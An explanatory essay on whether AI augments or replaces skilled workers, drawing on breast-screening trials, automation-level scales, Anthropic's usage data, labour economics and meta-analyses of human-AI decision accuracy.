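# Augmenting people with AI or replacing their roles, and designing for what people expect

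## What the question is and where it came from

Augmentation means using an artificial intelligence (AI) system to make a person more capable at a task or decision that remains theirs. Replacement means giving the system a person's position, including the decisions that went with it. Employers, hospitals and software designers choose between the two whenever they bring AI into skilled work, sometimes without noticing. The people who work with the system and the people whose cases it processes have expectations about how it should be used, and a design that ignores those expectations can fail even when the software is accurate.

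Breast screening is well suited to studying this choice because the same AI program can either support human readers or replace one. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes screening in the British National Health Service (NHS), which invites women between 50 and 70 every three years. Two readers each examine the mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Many readers are radiologists, doctors who specialise in interpreting images; others are breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers. If the two disagree, a further reading called arbitration decides. Some centres send every proposed recall to arbitration, even when the readers agree. American programmes mostly use one reader, while other countries use two, according to *Diagnostic accuracy,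 fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Double reading requires many trained readers, who are scarce. The UK is 30% short of clinical radiologists, and Warren and colleagues cite a forecast that the shortage will reach 40% by 2028.

### Three uses of one program

In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screens and identified three uses of AI: marking the image, replacing the second reader, and triage. They counted only two prospective studies. Most of the others ran old scans through a workflow that no clinic had used, so the workload figures are mostly estimates.

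In the lightest use of AI, the software marks suspicious areas on the scan, usually with a risk score, and the radiologists read the scan as before and decide for themselves. Nobody loses their job, and a woman who believes that two trained people have looked at her scan is still right. The marks may still change the radiologists' judgement, since a mark draws the eye to one spot and perhaps away from others. The two studies of this arrangement suggest that it finds 31% more cancers, but the uncertainty ranges from 10% fewer to 91% more, so this is very weak evidence.

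Software can also take the second reader's place. Warren and colleagues tested this on past scans of 50,000 women from two London centres, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions. They kept the first human reader's original decision, replaced the second reader's with the software's, and had 22 readers arbitrate wherever the centre's rules required it. Sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, was 49.2%, against 48.0% with two human readers. Both figures look low because they count cancers found only in the following 39 months. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the process correctly cleared, was 96.8%, against 96.5%. Google built the software and employed several of the authors, and no woman's care depended on the outcome. But the comparison is large and includes real human arbitration, which most earlier studies only simulated.

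Replacing the second reader with software halved the number of human readings but increased arbitrations. These rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, because the software and the first reader disagreed more often than two people had. They rose by 22% at the other centre, which already arbitrated every recall.

The person left to check the software may also judge its opinion differently from a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment on the scans of 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. Either software or a radiologist gave the first opinion, and another radiologist gave the second. The second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion when it came from the software. However, the software raised more false alarms than the human first readers did, and final accuracy was lower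 when the software gave the first opinion.

When software replaces the second reader, only one person looks at a patient's scan, though she may have assumed that two did. Some designs limit when this happens. In the workflows tested in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, the software replaces the second reader only when its result matches the first reader's (in one version, only when both results are "no recall"), and a second person reads every other scan.

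In triage, software scores each scan for risk before anyone reads it. Two people read a scan with a high score, and one person reads a scan with a low score. Across the studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, triage kept cancer detection steady while cutting initial readings by 44% to 70% and recalls by 11%. This arrangement has the most to offer a service that is short of radiologists. But it also leaves those radiologists with a more difficult set of scans, and in some designs no one ever looks at the images of women whose scans score low.

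### Tasks and roles

A task is one piece of work with a recognisable output. Reading a mammogram is a task, and the output is a decision whether to recall the patient. A role is a social position that combines many tasks with duties, authority, accountability and relationships. A consultant radiologist reads scans, but she also arbitrates, trains juniors, talks to worried patients and answers for a missed cancer. Both involve judgement, which is reaching a decision when the evidence does not settle the matter, as with a faint shadow that might be a tumour or overlapping tissue.

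Automation applies to tasks, which AI performs with little or no human input. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines it as the "independent accomplishment of a function" that a human formerly carried out. Older usage was looser. A 1956 definition, which Gawron quotes in *Automation in Aviation* (2019), begins with the "replacement of man by machine", as though automating the work and removing the worker were the same thing.

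Automating tasks and replacing roles are often different things, as the London figures show. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, less than the half that a count of readings alone would suggest. Their estimate assumes that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. They add that different professional groups may do the two kinds of work, so one group could lose much of its work while another gains some disputed cases. The software has taken over the position of second reader, including its vote, but not the role of radiologist, although that role now contains a different mix of tasks. Someone who forecasts jobs from a list of automatable tasks will miss these changes unless they also consider how the remaining tasks will be bundled and who will be responsible for them.

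### Licklider and Engelbart

The idea that computers should work with people, and need not imitate them, is about as old as AI research. Much early work aimed to match human performance. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. By 1960, a program of Herbert Gelernter's was proving theorems in plane geometry at roughly the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and making similar mistakes. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson much later called the pursuit of human-like machines the "Turing Trap".

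That comparison with the Brooklyn students comes from *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, converting other people's measurements into comparable form, and plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once they existed. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but the log still suggested a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

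Licklider placed this partnership between two other arrangements. In "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed, the human operator supplies all the initiative and the machine extends the arm or eye. The other extreme is artificial intelligence that needs no partner. He also described a failed version of full automation, in which designers set out to remove the operators and kept them only for the functions they could not feasibly automate. He wrote that the people who remain in such systems are there "more to help than to be helped". It may be unclear which of these descriptions fits a radiologist who spends the day judging the software's alarms.

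Licklider expected computers to do some diagnosis and pattern-matching but to hold "a clearly secondary status in those areas". Screening software now diagnoses by pattern-matching, and in the London study its vote was equal to the first reader's. Licklider also did not think the partnership between people and computers would last for ever, although some people cite him for the view that augmentation is the permanent ideal. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and argued only for the value of the interim, which he thought might last 10, 15 or 500 years.

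Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) gave the other half of the tradition its name. Engelbart, an engineer writing for the US Air Force's research office, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His example was an architect working at a large screen with a computer "clerk". The architect sketches a building on a hillside, and the clerk redraws the view, looks things up in the catalogue and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect still makes every choice about the building.

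Licklider divided the work between two dissimilar partners, whereas Engelbart treated the person and the equipment as a single system to be designed. He identified four means of augmentation (artifacts, language, working methods, and training) and held that improving one would require changes in the others. On this view, a hospital that buys marking software gets only the artifact. Whether its radiologists become more capable also depends on how they learn to interpret a risk score and when they see it during the reading.

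### Levels of automation

Licklider and Engelbart described good partnerships but gave no way to compare designs. Engineers working on aircraft and control rooms needed one, and the best known is the ten-level scale that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, which Gawron reproduces. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, does so only on request at level 8 and at its own discretion at level 9, and ignores the person at level 10.

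Ordinary double reading without software is at level 1. If the software recommends either recall or no recall and a radiologist then decides, that is level 4. The Swedish MASAI trial came close to level 6 for women whose software risk scores were in the top 1%. They were to be recalled by default, but a radiologist could veto the recall if it was an obvious false positive.

The level of automation matters for judgement because people who do less of the work may be less ready to take it back. Gawron describes a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris on performance when the automation failed. People who had been working manually gave the most correct responses, and those under full automation gave the fewest.

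A single number on the scale can still leave out a lot. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens themselves separated four functions that a designer can automate: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Software that marks a mammogram automates some of the analysis but leaves the decision to the radiologist. In a simulated Danish workflow in Sossavi and colleagues' review, the software cleared the lowest-scoring scans and recalled the highest-scoring women without a reader, while two radiologists read everything in between. The same system was therefore near the top of the scale for some women and near the bottom for others. The scale also doesn't describe the radiologist's role, so it doesn't distinguish a radiologist who has the time and authority to use her veto from one who has neither.

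### Why expectations enter

So far the measures have been accuracy and workload, but a system can do well on both and still not do what people expect of it. An expectation here may be a prediction of what will happen or a belief about what ought to happen, and patients, staff and the wider public may expect different things of the same software.

Patients probably expect an explanation. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which two people read each scan as usual and AI software then gave an extra opinion. If the software flagged a scan that the readers had cleared, senior readers looked again, and some women were called back for tests. A clinician met these women and explained that the AI tool had detected a region of interest. A service that skipped this conversation would find the same cancers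 with the same accuracy, but it would leave women to wonder why they had been called back, or to learn only later that software had been involved.

Staff expect a colleague who flags a problem to be able to show why. In the London study, the arbitrating readers overruled the software in 93 cases where it had recalled a woman who had cancer or would later be diagnosed with it. They were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of those cases, against 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. Experts had marked the true position of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the software had marked the wrong place, so a reader who checked the mark had good reason to reject the recall. In another 24 cases the software had marked only the cancer, and the readers still overruled it. Before arbitration, the first reader and the software had between them flagged 32.4% of the cancers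 that later caused symptoms between screening rounds, and afterwards only 8.8% were still flagged. But arbitration also removed most of the false alarms, so always following the software would not have solved the problem.

Sossavi and colleagues write that public acceptance of AI in screening depends on oversight, equity and demonstrable benefit. Good average results are least helpful for judging equity, because they can hide differences between groups. Warren and colleagues compared the software-assisted process with two human readers across 29 subgroups, including age bands, ethnic groups and levels of deprivation, and saw no notable differences. However, 25 of the subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer, too few for a precise estimate of how many the process catches. The evidence that the system works equally well for different groups of women is therefore encouraging, but for most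 of these groups it is not yet firm.

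## What separates augmenting a person from replacing a role

People use "augmentation" to mean several different things, so two radiologists could agree about everything a piece of screening software does and still disagree about whether it augments or replaces them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, looks at how a user and the system exchange messages. A group at Stanford University asks how much human involvement a task needs. Three economists ask what happens to the value of human expertise. The answers often differ, and it is easy to cite a figure for one question as if it answered another.

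### Classifying conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025, provides detailed usage figures. Its January 2026 report, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), describes five types of conversation and counts two as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user also hands over the task but comes back with corrections, such as asking for a more casual version of an edited email. The report counts the other three types as augmentation: task iteration, where the user and Claude work on something together; learning, where the user asks for information or an explanation; and validation, where the user asks for feedback on their own work.

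Feedback loops and task iteration can be hard to tell apart. A conversation in which someone asks for a more casual email, then a shorter one, then a new opening could plausibly count as either. A Claude model classifies the conversations, so the published shares depend partly on how it labels such cases.

In February 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported the first result as 57% augmentation and 43% automation. Anthropic later put the January 2025 figures at 56% and 41%, perhaps because it now counts a few conversations in neither group. By August 2025, automation led on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, by 49% to 47%. In November, augmentation led again, by 52% to 45%. PPC Land, a trade publication, gives 53% augmentation for February 2026.

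These changes are hard to interpret. The share of directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025, then fell to 32% in November. But between August and November Anthropic changed the model that classifies the conversations, and it says that different models can give different results, though the effect tends to be modest. It had also added features such as persistent memory, which may have encouraged people to work with Claude over several turns. Anthropic still saw an underlying trend towards automation, because automation's share was higher in November (45%) than in January (41%). The February figure doesn't strengthen that case, and it seems safer to conclude that chat users have divided roughly evenly between automation and augmentation throughout.

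Automation appears much more common in business use than in chat. Companies can connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), and in November 2025 about three-quarters of this traffic was classified as automation. Some of this is expected, since a program that sends Claude thousands of invoices has no person at the keyboard. However, each API record contains only one request and one reply, with no link to earlier ones. The classifier would therefore receive a long collaboration in fragments, each of which might look like a simple handover. The true gap between business and chat use could be smaller than the measured one.

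*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that automation fell sharply in API traffic in February 2026. Over the same period, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, came to supply a large share of that traffic, and it splits coding work into many small requests. The fall may therefore reflect how the work was recorded rather than businesses becoming more collaborative.

Whether AI augments a person or automates the work can depend on the product, even when the output is the same. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compares ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, with Claude Code. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Across all outputs, Claude Code users leave more of the decisions to Claude. About two-thirds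 of that difference comes from people delegating more within the same kinds of work, and the rest comes from a different mix of work.

The bigger weakness of this approach is that counting exchanges doesn't show who made the decisions. Anthropic acknowledges this, giving the example of "Translate this paragraph into French", which counts as highly automated although it leaves Claude little to decide. The opposite case is more troubling. A manager might spend half an hour asking Claude to explain the strengths of two job candidates, then appoint whichever one it recommends. The conversation would probably count as learning, and so as augmentation, although Claude in effect chose the candidate.

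A conversation also doesn't show what happens to people outside it. If a lawyer asks Claude for a summary that a trainee used to write, the lawyer has delegated a task and still has a job, but the trainee has lost some work and doesn't appear in the data. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users that Anthropic linked to their usage, the people with the largest share of automated sessions were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay and job security. Respondents in general worried more about other people's jobs than their own, especially those of junior colleagues. Frequent Claude users are not typical workers, and these data don't measure actual job losses, but the survey suggests that the share of automated conversations is a poor guide to who is at risk.

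### The Human Agency Scale

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, start from the task and ask how much a person needs to be involved in it. They are interested in AI agents, systems that carry out work of several steps on someone's behalf using software tools. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels, which one can illustrate with a task from their own materials, a credit analyst judging how risky a loan would be:

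- **H1:** The agent does the whole task alone. The analyst simply receives a risk rating.
- **H2:** The agent needs a little human input to perform at its best. The analyst might supply a missing financial statement.
- **H3:** The agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** The agent can't complete the task successfully without human input, such as the analyst's opinion of the borrower's management.
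- **H5:** The agent can't function unless the person is involved continuously.

Shao and colleagues consider H1 and H2 suited to automation and H3 to H5 suited to augmentation. They contrast the scale with the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which are based on what the machine can do. They also insist that a higher level is not necessarily better. An H1 task may be tedious work that the analyst would be glad to lose.

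This scale is better than a simple choice between automating a task and leaving it alone. It also avoids judging a whole occupation at once, since the analyst's loan assessments and her routine filing can have different levels. But H3 is a problem because it combines a way of working with a result. It takes an experiment to find out whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two working alone, which researchers call synergy. A pair could share the work equally and do worse than the software would alone, and it is unclear where that pair would belong on the scale.

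The scale also mixes what a task needs with what a worker wants. Shao and colleagues use it to record the level of involvement that workers desire, but they ask how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". An analyst who enjoys assessing loans but thinks software could do it perfectly well would have to answer that no collaboration is needed. A separate question about how much she would like AI to do the task for her would capture her reluctance. Need is also hard to establish. When AI experts rated the same tasks for the level of involvement that was technically feasible, their agreement was only moderate (0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

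The research organisation Epoch AI places the boundary elsewhere. Its scale, described in Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, separates work where AI collaborates with people from work where it leads a task from start to finish under supervision. On that scale, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's own AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A task that Claude leads might be H2 on the Human Agency Scale, since the supervisor contributes little to the work. Yet the supervisor may still have the authority to stop it and the responsibility if it goes wrong, so a single level can't show both how much a person does and how much she is in charge of.

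### What happens to expertise

A worker may care less about how often she intervenes than about whether anyone will still pay for her expertise. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) addresses the second concern. It defines "pro-worker" technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and divides technologies into five categories. Most of its examples come from electrical work.

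| Category | Example | Value of human expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper replaces an older electric one | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Falls | No |
| New task-creating | Fibre optics and occupancy sensors require new kinds of installation | Rises | Yes |
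| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter lets a technician measure blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for those who did the task before | Ambiguous |

Labour-augmenting technology augments people in the ordinary sense, by helping them do their existing work. It can still raise or lower their earnings, because it can also reduce the price of what they produce. If the electric tool lets an electrician install twice as much cable in an hour and competition then cuts the price per metre by 60%, an hour's work brings in a fifth less than before. If the price falls by only 30%, the same hour brings in 40% more.

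Automation also differs in which parts of a job it takes over. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but resisted AI, including with a strike in 2023, although both automate part of writing. Word processors saved them time but didn't replace the expertise studios pay for, which is making up stories. AI could make that expertise cheap. Counting automated tasks would miss this difference, because retyping a page and inventing a plot would each count as one task.

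Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference for individual workers with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through each repair. The AMT Assistant (AMT stands for aviation maintenance technician) suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who still has to know the work. AMT Liftoff teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft. They expect the Automator to lower mechanics' pay, because airlines would no longer need to pay for training. The Assistant extends mechanics' abilities but may expose experienced ones to competition from novices. Only Liftoff prepares people for work that hardly anyone does yet, so it doesn't disadvantage existing workers.

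The Automator also shows that human involvement can be a misleading measure of augmentation. It can't do anything without a person holding the screwdriver, so the person is involved from beginning to end, but only supplies manual labor. Shao and colleagues limit their scale to work at a computer, which excludes this case, but the same problem could arise in an office. A clerk who spends all day answering an agent's questions and copying figures into it would be at H5, despite needing little expertise and having little say in the result.

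The economists' approach also has difficulties. They describe technology that creates new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker, yet they note that Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and that these paid poorly because almost anyone could learn them. They answer that this was closer to "more work" than to "new work". That is reasonable, but it means one can't tell whether a technology is unambiguously pro-worker until one knows whether the new expertise is scarce. The test is also demanding, since a tool could make every mechanic in a hangar better at the job and still not qualify.

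### One person's automation can be another's augmentation

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb object to treating automation and augmentation as opposites. They argue that automating one person's task can augment another person. If so, whether a technology augments or replaces "workers" depends on which workers one means.

The pulse oximeter is a good test case, although it is not AI. As Acemoglu and colleagues describe it, measuring a patient's blood oxygen used to take a phlebotomist to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. With the oximeter, a medical technician can read the level quickly. This would count as automation if classified by how the person and device interact, because the technician attaches the device and receives an answer. The Human Agency Scale would give a similar result, since the measurement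 needs very little human input. The effect on expertise, however, differs from person to person. The medical technician can do something she couldn't do before, while the phlebotomist and the laboratory lose some work. The doctor may also lose a task, but could gain time for more complex patients.

Defining augmentation as making a person more capable at a task that remains theirs doesn't fit perfectly either. The measurement was never the technician's task, and she took it over from other people. It's fairer to say that the oximeter augments her role by adding to what she can do, and automates a task in several other roles. It doesn't replace the role of the phlebotomist, who still draws blood for other tests.

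People disagree in much the same way about triage in breast screening, as used in the Swedish MASAI trial. The one person who reads a low-scoring scan still has to examine the image and decide, so that decision needs as much human involvement as before. But a second person no longer reads the scan because of the software, which is automation if we count tasks in the ordinary way.

Whether this makes radiologists' expertise more valuable depends on the service. In Britain, where radiologists are scarce, they could spend the time saved on difficult scans, arbitration and patients, and nobody would need to lose their job. A service with enough readers might employ fewer of them to do the same screening. The same software, saving the same number of readings, could therefore augment radiologists in one service and replace some of them in another, depending on how managers used the time.

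Part of a decision can move to the software even when a person stays involved and still needs expertise, which none of the three approaches quite addresses. In MASAI, the highest-scoring women were recalled by default, but a radiologist could veto the recall. Spotting an obvious false positive takes expertise, but she had less freedom to decide than with an ordinary scan because the default had already settled the doubtful cases in favour of recall.

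### From tasks to jobs

The same pattern appears within occupations. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic estimated what would be left of various jobs if workers gave up every task that already appears in conversations with Claude. Travel agents would no longer plan itineraries or calculate costs, but would still print tickets and collect payments. Property managers would no longer do routine record-keeping, but would still negotiate contracts and arrange loans. Losing these tasks would make the travel agent's job less skilled and the property manager's more skilled.

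Using a framework by Autor and Neil Thompson, Anthropic suggests that travel agents' wages might fall while their numbers grow, because more people could do the simpler job. Property managers might earn more while their numbers shrink. Wages and employment in an occupation can therefore move in opposite directions, so AI could be good for the property managers who keep their jobs but bad for people who can't get one.

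These projections are rough. They assume that people stop doing any task that Claude is seen to do, but many users check or rework its output. They also measure a task's skill by the schooling it seems to require, which undervalues practical expertise. For example, connecting wires to circuit breakers looks low-skilled, though doing it safely takes considerable expertise.

The tasks that remain can also become more valuable. Anthropic cites a 2026 argument by Gans and Goldfarb about bottlenecks, the tasks that AI can't do and that hold up everything else. If software does the rest of a job, the person who can do those tasks may earn more, at least until AI can do the whole job. This could apply to a radiologist who settles disputed scans, since replacing the second reader with software increased the number of disputes.

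Bottleneck tasks that AI doesn't speed up can greatly reduce its effect on productivity. Anthropic first estimated that the time Claude saves on individual tasks could raise American labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. It then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the tasks within an occupation can substitute for one another. The original estimate corresponds to an elasticity of 1; at 0.5, where tasks depend more on each other, the gain falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. A teacher who plans lessons in half the time, for instance, still has to spend the same hours in the classroom. Adding up the time saved on individual tasks would therefore exaggerate the effect on the whole job, and an employer who cut staff in proportion could have too few people left to do the rest of the work.

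There is still little evidence on how employers are reorganising jobs. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. All the companies were Anthropic's customers, so their experience may not be typical, and interviews can't establish how many jobs AI has affected.

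Their answers do show a gap in the usual idea of replacement. If a company dismisses nobody but stops recruiting junior analysts because Claude now does their work, AI hasn't replaced anyone in a job they already held. But the people who would have been hired have still lost something, and senior analysts may eventually have no one to succeed them. It makes sense to count a role as replaced when an employer would otherwise have filled it, even if nobody had to leave. This is harder to measure than a layoff because it requires estimating who the company would have hired without AI.

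### Choosing a definition

Which definition to use depends on the decision. A software designer who wants to know whether people check and revise a system's output can learn a lot from conversation patterns, provided the records show whole sessions. But percentages drawn from those conversations don't forecast employment, and a rise in augmentation on Claude.ai doesn't show that fewer people are losing work.

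The Human Agency Scale is more useful to a manager deciding which parts of a job to hand over, because it allows a different answer for each task. She would do better to ask her staff separately how much involvement a task needs and how much they want, because she needs to know where those answers differ before introducing the system. The effect on expertise matters most for predicting pay or deciding which technologies a government should encourage. Assessing that effect requires information about prices and about everyone who does the task, including people who will never use the tool.

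Assigning responsibility requires knowing who makes the decision and who answers for it, so the distinction between automating a task and replacing a role is worth keeping, even though the economists' categories are more useful for understanding wages. A patient who wants to know whether a doctor decided to recall her learns little from the number of tasks the software performed.

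## When a person with AI judges better than either alone

Patients may care less about who made a decision than about whether it was right. Researchers use two tests of whether AI improves people's decisions. A product passes the augmentation test if people decide better with it than alone. The stricter test, synergy, also requires them to decide better than the AI alone.

A product can easily achieve augmentation, where people with AI do better than people alone, without achieving synergy, where they also do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, and people who saw an AI prediction were right 69% of the time. A company selling the software could truthfully advertise a 14-point improvement. But the AI alone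 scored 73%, so the customer would have done better to accept every prediction. When the same researchers tried the set-up on photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, achieving both augmentation and synergy.

The right test depends on which alternatives are available. If a hospital can't let software decide alone, for legal or ethical reasons, it mainly needs to know whether its doctors judge better with the software than without it. If the software could decide alone, the hospital also needs to know whether doctors and software together judge better than the software by itself. The London screening study doesn't test either of these exactly, because it mainly compared one reader plus software with two readers.

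### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each effect size compares performance under one set of conditions on one measure. To put different measures on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). A g of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation above the other.

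| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation: pair against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy: pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

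On average, AI helped people considerably, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The estimate for creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although it is significantly better than the estimate for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that a person can leave to AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers.

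Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. This fits the bird and hotel review results, but the experiments don't test it directly.

The averages are a poor guide to a particular product, because results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the data provide little evidence about other arrangements. The review also left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. The average for augmentation may be too high, because there were signs that studies showing a benefit were more likely to be published.

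### Experiments with newer models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so their results might not apply to the generative models people use now. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, reviews experiments with generative AI and updates itself as new papers appear. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, augmentation averaged 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and for these synergy averaged −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

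AI agents searched for and screened the papers for this review and extracted the data, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may be wrong. Still, the review found the same pattern as the first in almost entirely different studies, so the shortfall was unlikely to be limited to older software. The scarcity of measurements of AI alone is itself a problem, because an organisation that never takes this measurement can't discover that its staff are making the results worse. Vaccaro said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

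In a randomised trial in kidney medicine, people diagnosed cases more accurately with AI than without it, but much less accurately than the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Those without AI included the correct diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time. Those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 57.5% of the time, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

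In other medical trials, AI help ranged from barely improving doctors' performance to bringing it close to the AI's own. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved doctors' diagnoses. Bentegeac and colleagues report that it made no significant difference, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than both groups of doctors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the AI wrote a synthesis of its own assessment and the clinician's, pointing out where they disagreed. Clinicians scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether the AI or the clinician went first, against 75% with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the pairs' scores.

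All these trials gave doctors written cases, with the facts already selected. A real patient may leave out an important symptom, and a doctor who notices the omission could contribute something the trials couldn't measure.

Results outside medicine are also mixed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of three people with an AI model on judgements about AI safety, such as whether a model was deceptive or biased. The committees scored 62.5% and the model 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored more than ten points above either. But the methods the researchers tried for choosing between the answers added little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar result with GPT-5-mini and members of the public. The best combination scored 69.3%, only 0.4 points above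 the AI alone.

Combining people with AI again looks more promising for creative work. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), mixed groups of people and AI agents scored 87.8 on a creative search task, compared with about 65 for groups using a single AI model. Groups combining two different models scored only 72.8, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement from including people.

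An expert does not always work better with AI than alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial in which 16 highly experienced programmers worked on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools. The tools dated from early 2025, so programmers today might do better.

### The arithmetic of overriding

A simple formula shows why synergy is so hard to reach. Suppose software makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, and a radiologist then accepts or reverses it. Let *a* be the probability that the software is right. Let *c* be the share of its errors that the radiologist catches, and *w* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrides. The final decision is right if the software was right and she left it alone, or if the software was wrong and she reversed it:

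**joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c***

If software reads 1,000 scans and is right on 90% of them, it makes 100 errors. A radiologist who catches 40% of those errors corrects 40 decisions. If she also overrides 5% of the 900 correct answers, she introduces 45 new errors, and joint accuracy is 89.5%, slightly worse than the software alone. If she overrides only 3%, she introduces 27, and joint accuracy rises to 91.3%. In this example, a difference of two percentage points in how often she overrides correct answers determines whether her involvement helps.

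For the pair to beat the software, the radiologist must correct more errors than she introduces, so (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *aw*. Synergy also requires the pair to beat the radiologist working alone. If the software is 90% accurate, she must catch its errors at more than 9 times the rate at which she overrides its correct answers, and if it is 99% accurate, at more than 99 times that rate. At 99% accuracy, the software would make only ten errors in 1,000 scans, so even if she caught all ten, the pair would beat the software only if she overrode no more than nine of its 990 correct answers.

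This may partly explain why pairs did badly where the AI alone did better than the person alone. Even if people were no worse at spotting errors, they had fewer errors to catch and more correct answers they could wrongly override. A pair that achieves synergy this year could also lose it when the software improves, even if the person judges just as well as before.

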